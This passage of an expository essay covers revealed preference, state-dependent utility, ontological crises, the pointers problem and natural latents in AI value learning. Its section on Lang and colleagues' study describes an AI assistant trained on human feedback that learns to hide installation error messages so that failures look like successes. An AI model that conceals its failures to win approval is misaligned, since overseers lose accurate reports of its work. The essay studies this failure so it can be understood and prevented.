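| 0.2 | −1 | (0.2 − 0.8) × −1 = 0.6 |

The agent in the last row wants the pump stopped and believes that putting the lever up will probably stop it. The outsider can't tell which state of the pump the agent wants.

The same problem arises for ordinary bets. Suppose a bet pays x₁ in one state and x₂ in another, the states have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a unit of money is worth k₁ in the first state and k₂ in the second. Call k₁ and k₂ the stakes. The bet's expected utility is

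p₁k₁x₁ + p₂k₂x₂

With probabilities (1/2, 1/2) and stakes (2, 1), the expected utility p₁k₁x₁ + p₂k₂x₂ is x₁ + x₂/2. With probabilities (2/3, 1/3) and stakes (1, 1), it is 2x₁/3 + x₂/3. The second formula is always two thirds of the first, so both rank all bets in the same order. Choices between bets reveal the ratio of p₁k₁ to p₂k₂, here 2 to 1, but not how much of it comes from probability and how much from utility.

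Savage's 1954 theory, which derives probabilities from choices, avoids this problem by assuming that preferences are state-independent. A person who prefers one prize to another must prefer it in every state. This assumption can fail, since an umbrella is worth more than sunglasses in the rain and less in the sun. Savage also needs each prize to have the same utility in every state, and choices can't establish this. The person with stakes (2, 1) prefers more money to less in both states, so their preferences between amounts of money are state-independent. Savage's method still assigns this person probabilities of (2/3, 1/3), although they consider the states equally likely.

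The choice of prize can also change the inferred probabilities. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in the first state and 200 in the second. If somebody values a dollar equally in both states, an economist who assumes that dollars have constant utility will infer probabilities of (1/2, 1/2). But for the same person, a yen is worth twice as much in the first state as in the second, so an economist who assumes that yen have constant utility will infer (2/3, 1/3).

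Edi Karni has criticised the assumption of state-independence and worked with others on alternatives. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) add the preferences a person would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. For example, suppose someone trades money between two states at 2 to 1 in their actual bets. If they would also trade at 2 to 1 when told that the states were equally likely, this suggests that their stakes are (2, 1), so their actual probabilities must be (1/2, 1/2). If they would instead trade at 1 to 1 when told this, their stakes are equal and their actual probabilities are (2/3, 1/3).

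According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this method doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities. A system that does guarantee one began with Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), and *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises it. In this system, a person ranks both ordinary bets and lotteries whose outcomes combine a state with a prize, such as "the pump runs and you have 5 dollars" or "the pump is stopped and you have 20 dollars". Within any one state, the two rankings must agree.

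If someone values a running pump for its own sake, by an amount c, this adds p₁c to the value of every bet, because betting doesn't change whether the pump runs. Choices between bets therefore can't reveal c, which is the preference at issue. Lotteries over states can reveal it, because they change how likely the pump is to run.

But for a state that nobody can observe, these methods have to rely on what people say. Nobody can settle a bet on whether the pump ran, or run a lottery over the pump's states without some way of controlling it. People can still answer hypothetical questions, but a strict defender of revealed preference doesn't accept their answers as evidence.

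### Learning values from people who see only observations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems on people's comparisons of their behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the people making the comparisons see only part of that behaviour. They assume that an evaluator has values for the underlying states and forms beliefs about those states from observations. Let V(o) be the average value of the states according to the evaluator's beliefs after observation o. The evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability

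1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (V(o) − V(o′))))

where β measures how reliably the evaluator chooses the option that seems better. From enough comparisons, a learning system that knows β can work out all the differences in V.

If the system assumes that the evaluator sees everything, it learns to produce behaviour that looks good. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A log with no message might mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never attempted the installation. Lang and colleagues calculate that training favours hiding errors over leaving them visible unless an evaluator who sees no message assigns a hidden failure a probability above 5 ÷ (5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. For r = 1, that threshold is 5/6. The assistant controls what the evaluator sees, much as an agent with a delusion box controls its own observations.

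A better-designed system could take the evaluator's limited view into account. Random errors in the observations needn't prevent it from learning the values of the states. For example, suppose two equally likely states are worth −1 and 2, and each observation points to the right state with probability 2/3. The two observations then have average values of 0 and 1. If the system knows how accurate the evaluator believes the observations to be, it can calculate that the states' values differ by 3.

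If the learner doesn't know the evaluator's beliefs, it faces the problem of revealed preference again, because different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same evaluations. If the evaluator believes the observations have accuracy q, the difference between the two average values is (2q − 1) times the difference between the states' values. An observed difference of 1 could mean a believed accuracy of 2/3 and state values 3 apart, or a believed accuracy of 5/6 and state values 1.5 apart. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values, provided that correct beliefs would determine the values up to a constant.

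In some cases, even complete knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs isn't enough. Lang and colleagues give this observation model:

| State | Chance of observation 1 | Chance of observation 2 | Chance of observation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The row for C is the average of the rows for A and B. If the evaluator starts with equal probabilities for the three states, Bayes' rule gives (4/9, 2/9, 3/9) after observation 1, (2/9, 4/9, 3/9) after observation 2, and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) after observation 3. Now add 1 to the value of A, 1 to the value of B and −2 to the value of C. The average values change by

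After observation 1: 4/9 + 2/9 − 2 × 3/9 = 0

After observation 2: 2/9 + 4/9 − 2 × 3/9 = 0

After observation 3: 1/3 + 1/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0

None of the evaluator's judgements changes. We can add or subtract (1, 1, −2) as often as we like, so very different values lead to the same feedback:

| Values of A, B and C | Average after observation 1 | Average after observation 2 | Average after observation 3 |
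|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 1 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 4, 1, −1 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2, −1, 3 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

C is the middle state for the first evaluator, the worst for the second and the best for the third. A system that learns only from their comparisons can't determine whether to seek or avoid C. A different prior doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the evaluator's prior is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the change that makes no difference to the comparisons is (1, 2, −4).

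The paper's general theorem covers sequences of states. A change in values is undetectable, apart from a constant, exactly when it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs after every possible sequence of observations. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that it had, adding 9 to the value of success with hiding and subtracting 1 from the value of success without it does not change the evaluator's judgements. But a system that learned the changed values could have a strong incentive to hide errors.

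The timing of observations can sometimes provide information that a single observation can't. In another of the paper's examples, two states look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time, so the evaluator's probabilities for them depend on how long it takes for something else to appear. A short delay and a long one give two different averages of the states' values, which are enough to determine both.

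Lang and colleagues also tested their approach in four versions of the software examples, using a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found it three times, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback hadn't fully determined the values.

### Hidden preferences and empty preferences

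These results show that outsiders sometimes can't discover what an agent prefers. Concluding that there is nothing to discover requires the further assumption that a preference is only a pattern of choices. Lang and colleagues instead assume that evaluators have values for states from the start, and the ambiguity is about what a learning system can find out about those values.

Even someone who accepts the extra premise should distinguish the three evaluators in the table. Suppose the evaluators could see two observations from the same state. After observation 1 followed by observation 2, the probabilities of A, B and C are 8/25, 8/25 and 9/25. The average value is 1.24 for the evaluator who considers C the worst state and 1.40 for the one who considers it the best. After observation 3 twice, the average is 1.33 for both, so these two evaluators would rank the two pairs of observations in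 opposite orders. They would choose differently with better evidence, although their actual feedback is identical.

The extra premise matters most when no possible evidence would separate the agents. The lever agents in the first two rows of their table, with chances of 0.8 and 0.9, might make the same choices in every situation they could face. But an engineer who inspected their programs could find different numbers, stored separately as probabilities and utilities. The agents use these numbers to make decisions, so it is reasonable to count the numbers as different beliefs and preferences even if no choice reveals the difference.

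Inspecting the agents' programs helps less with the agent that wants the pump stopped. It gives "up" a 0.8 chance of stopping the pump and prefers a stopped pump by 1. The agent that wants the pump to run has the same probability and preference strength, but for a running pump. Their programs can be identical except for the name of the preferred state. If the names are only labels, the engineer would find the same numbers used in the same way in both programs.

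Something has to connect the agent's preferred state to a running pump rather than a stopped one. The agent might have learned what running pumps are like by observing other pumps, and use the same part of its model for the pump in the sealed room. A parent who wants their children to be happy after the parent's death has a similar connection, because they have seen their children happy. If the preferred state has no such connection, either through the agent's past or through the rest of its model, there is little reason to say that the agent wants the pump to run. But the connection doesn't require the agent ever to observe this particular pump.

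## Preferences when the agent's model of the world changes

An agent that wants the pump to run has a state called "running" in its model and gives that state a utility of 1. Suppose it learns that the sealed room contains two smaller pumps instead of one. Its new model has four states, because each pump can be running or stopped. The utility is presumably still 1 if both run, and it is still 0 if neither does. But the old utility function gives no number for the states in which only one pump runs, because the old model had no such states.

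Some revisions to the agent's model are easy to handle. If the agent learns to distinguish running on mains power from running on the battery, it can assign both new states the utility of the old one. Other revisions remove the things the agent values from its model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent with a classical model of physics that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what its environment consists of. Until the agent resolves the crisis, it can't evaluate any state of its new model, so it can't plan.

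A utility function over histories avoids the crisis because the possible observations stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about an agent's effects on the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

### The pointers problem

People also value things as their own models represent them. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) uses a textbook agent to explain the resulting difficulty. The agent has a causal model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected value of u(X), where X is the variables in its model. Most of these variables are latent. A person's eyes receive only light, but the person's model contains trees, cars and other people, and the person's values are about them.

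Wentworth describes two intuitions about values that are hard to reconcile. The first is that people want the things themselves, not their estimates of them. Someone who hopes that a friend missing for ten years is living happily wants this to be true and doesn't just want to believe it. Many people refuse the experience machine for a similar reason. The second is that the inputs to people's values can't be complete physical states of the world, since people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The inputs seem to be high-level objects in a person's model, and the person may be wrong that those objects exist. Wentworth therefore calls it a type error to talk about values "actually being satisfied" outside the model. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

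Within a single model, a thing is clearly distinct from an estimate of it, since the pump is either running or stopped whatever probability the agent gives to each. The distinction is harder to draw when we compare the estimate with something outside the model that produced it.

A latent variable may have no counterpart outside the model because the thing it represents doesn't exist, as with ghosts and perpetual motion machines, or because the model fits the world badly. Some variables also exist only implicitly. A person's model can represent the happiness of a stranger they have never thought about, because it contains rules for filling in such details when needed. The person may care about that stranger, but nobody could find the relevant variable by listing the person's thoughts.

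New options can fall outside a model too. Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not fit into a premodern thinker's model of the world at all. If someone with a better model wants to help this thinker, they face a dilemma. Using the thinker's model may lead to wrong forecasts, but in the better model the thinker's utility function may have no defined inputs. (Hibbard's agent has a similar problem if its designer's description fits no variable in the model it learns.)

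Wentworth thinks some latent variables are less fragile. The concept of a tree, for example, picks out a pattern that occurs in many places. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

### Caring about ghosts

In Wentworth's main example, someone wants ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that this seems harmless at first, since no ghost is unhappy either. If the person's utility has a separate term for ghosts, nothing anyone does changes that term, so the person's choices depend only on their other preferences.

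Demski therefore makes the case harder. Nearly everyone the person knows tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and the person uses these ghosts to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. When the person learns that there are no ghosts, they might react in different ways:

| Reaction | What the person still values |
|---|---|
| Drop the explanations but keep the values | Honesty, hard work, family |
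| Drop every value that the ghosts explained | Physical pleasure, beauty, dancing outside ceremonies |
| Sort through the values | Whatever they would have come to value anyway, without the ghost beliefs |

Expected utility theory can justify either of the first two reactions, depending on the person's original utility function. Suppose one person assigns a utility of 1 to pleasing the ghosts and 0 to honesty itself, while another assigns 1 to honesty itself and mentions ghosts only to explain why. As long as both are certain that honesty pleases the ghosts, they have equally strong reason to be honest. If they learn that there are no ghosts, honesty becomes worthless to the first person but keeps its full value for the second. Someone in Demski's example may not know which of these people they are, because they have never had to choose between honesty and pleasing the ghosts.

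Sorting through the values avoids this all-or-nothing choice, but it depends on what the person would have valued without the belief in ghosts, which may not have a single answer. Growing up with a different religion might have given the person different values than growing up with none.

One reply is that the person's beliefs already cover the possibility that there are no ghosts, so a helper only needs to predict how the person would react to the news that there are none. Demski accepts this for people who trust their own reactions, but he supposes that this person doesn't. The news would make their beliefs incoherent, and they would want to think carefully about which reactions were good. A helper could therefore correctly predict their first reaction without learning what they value.

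The same problem can arise without any belief in the supernatural. Demski points out that people talk about depression as if it were a hidden variable that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. With five symptoms, a model that connects every pair directly needs ten links, while a model with one hidden variable needs only five. The hidden variable might be useful for this reason alone. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 warning that latent variables "will never be anything beyond what has been specified in the model", although he adds that they can be extremely helpful.

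If Everitt is right about depression, someone who wants to cure it still has something to care about, because the symptoms are real. But once a helper's model replaces the single depression variable with the symptoms, the helper needs to know how much each symptom matters, and whether a patient who has lost three of the five is three fifths better or hardly better at all.

### Carrying a utility function into a new model

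De Blanc proposes a mechanical way to translate a utility function. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, a matrix Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x, and a matrix A of observation probabilities. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The agent looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities:

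U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

where t runs over the old states. The map should depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should simply match them up, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so.

To find such a map, the agent also needs a second one, φ⁻¹, which goes from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse of φ. Each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate the present state into the old model, apply the old transition probabilities and translate the result back. This gives φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. The models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁.

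De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) × log(P(i) ÷ Q(i)). It is zero if the distributions P and Q are the same, and it is large if Q gives little probability to something that is likely under P. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

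(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, but the text describes the version given here.)

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a search program ten times from random starting points, and the table shows the best map it found. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing in the old second cell.

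| New cell | Matching old cells | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The models match less well in the middle of the corridor. Moving right from the new second cell takes the agent to the third, but the translated prediction gives this only a 28% chance and puts most of the rest on the fourth cell, because in the old corridor one move right from the second cell led to the cell next to the right end. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the ends, but the new middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

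The rule that names don't matter can also make the method give the wrong result. Suppose an agent that only listens for the tiger wants it to be on the left, and believes its hearing is 85% accurate. It then discovers the wires to its microphones are crossed, so its accuracy is really 15%. The tiger hasn't moved, and the agent should still want it on the left. But in the new model, "tiger on the right" gives left growls 85% of the time, as "tiger on the left" did in the old one. Matching these two states makes de Blanc's quantity zero, while matching the states by name gives about 4.9. The method would therefore make the agent want the tiger on the right. The agent has only corrected its bridge hypothesis, which links its experiences to the world, but the method can't distinguish this from a renaming of the states.

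De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The search also got stuck at several different solutions, and an agent that used a different one might have ended up with different utilities. Demski points out that there may be no good translation between two models, whatever the method, and he would rather have a procedure that fails gracefully than one that uses the best translation available. A large minimum in de Blanc's formula could serve as a warning, but somebody would have to choose the threshold.

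### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that a latent variable in its model will have a counterpart in another model, without knowing that model. They note that concepts often carry over in practice. For instance, babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what the word might refer to.

Take two parts of the world that agents can observe, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions for a latent variable Λ:

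- Mediation: once the value of Λ is given, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Λ therefore accounts for everything that either part reveals about the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the state of a distant chunk.

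Suppose an old and a new model give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. By the theorem, the old latent is a function of every such new latent if and only if the old latent is natural.

A natural latent carries over because the value of the new latent determines its value. Once the new latent's value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. The old latent can be calculated from either, and the two results always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if they are constant, so the old latent can have only one value for each value of the new latent.

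In the other direction, the new model could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. The old latent is then a function of the new one only if X₁ determines it. The new model could also use X₂, so the old latent is guaranteed to be a function of the new one only if it is redundant, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

In the noisy pump sensor example, two models made the same predictions when the agent took two readings a day. The pump runs on 50% of days in the first model and 80% in the second. The pump's condition in the first model isn't a natural latent, because a single reading doesn't determine it, and it isn't a function of the condition in the second model. But suppose the agent takes 50 readings each morning and 50 each afternoon, and the pump's condition stays the same all day. With this redundancy, the agent can identify the condition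 from either batch with less than one error in 100,000 days. Any other model that explains why the morning and afternoon readings match must contain a variable that almost determines this condition.

An approximate version of the theorem measures errors by entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Unless the coin is close to fair, both batches have the same majority. If every bias is equally likely to begin with, someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about that majority.

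An error that is small in bits can still be large when measured by the agent's preferences. An event with a probability of 1% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but if the agent loses 1,000 units of utility by getting it wrong, the average loss is 10 units.

The theorem helps de Blanc's temperature agent. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about two separate chunks of gas and explains why they are related, it must contain something that approximately determines the old temperature, even if it doesn't include atoms. Before it sees any new model, the agent can also check whether its latent variables are natural.

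But many variables aren't natural latents, and some pairs of observables have no natural latent, even approximately. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observable alone and the two observables are independent given that quantity. Depression might fail this test if symptoms directly cause one another, because one group of symptoms could still be correlated with another among patients with the same level of depression.

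The theorem also doesn't apply to models that disagree in their predictions for X₁ and X₂, although failed predictions are a common reason for changing models. The two corridors, for example, differ in whether it takes three moves or four to get from one end to the other. The theorem requires agreement about only part of the world, so it can cover the conditions in which Newton's theory and general relativity make nearly the same predictions, but it doesn't determine what a Newtonian concept should mean where their predictions differ.

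The redundancy condition excludes the preferences that are hardest to translate. A natural latent is something that two separate observable parts of the world each determine. This rules out the pump with the unresponsive sensor and the happiness of a missing friend who left no trace. Even for a natural latent, the theorem matches its values in the old and new models by the observations that go with them. If the agent with crossed wires listens for two long stretches, the theorem links "tiger on the left" in the old model to "tiger on the right" in the new one, just as de Blanc's method does.

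### Whether a correspondence can be neutral

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Demski argues that nobody should impose a solution from outside, because the right way to handle a mismatch between models depends on the agent's preferences. If so, a designer who chose a general method for translating preferences between models would be deciding what the agent wants.

De Blanc's corridor example supports this objection. In the old corridor, the second cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right. In the new corridor, the second cell is one step from the left end, but the third is two steps from the right. An agent that liked the old cell because it was close to a door on the left should now want the second cell. An agent that liked it because it was two steps from a noisy machine on the right should want the third. Both agents had the same utility function in the old model,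 so no method that uses only the models and that function can treat both correctly. De Blanc's map gives the second cell a utility of 1 and the third 0.503, which suits neither agent.

The objection is weaker when the old variable is a natural latent. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so apart from approximation errors, the old variable has only one possible counterpart in the new model. If an agent wanted a room at 20 degrees and its new model still determines the temperature, the agent would need a reason to start wanting something else. There is still a choice about whether the agent cared about the temperature itself or the comfort of the people in the room, but that choice already existed in the old model.

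So the objection holds where the old model treated as one thing what the new model separates, as with the two pumps, the symptoms of depression and the reasons for honesty. For these cases, Demski proposes relying on the person's own standards. A helper doesn't need to share the person's model, but the person should have reason to believe that the helper's estimates track what the person cares about. For example, someone may trust a psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are better than they can, even if the psychiatrist's theory has no single variable for depression. Demski stresses that the helper's estimates should track the truth as the person conceives of it, not the person's own estimates, since a helper could make the two sets of estimates agree by fooling the person.

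This leaves the choice of correspondence to the person, but it doesn't always give an answer. The believer in ghosts has no settled standard for what should replace them, and Demski says that such a person needs philosophical help. De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify utilities for one model and have them translated into every other model before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a utility for each state of any model it might adopt, but the programmer would still have chosen a correspondence, perhaps without noticing, and with it the utility of the middle of a longer corridor.
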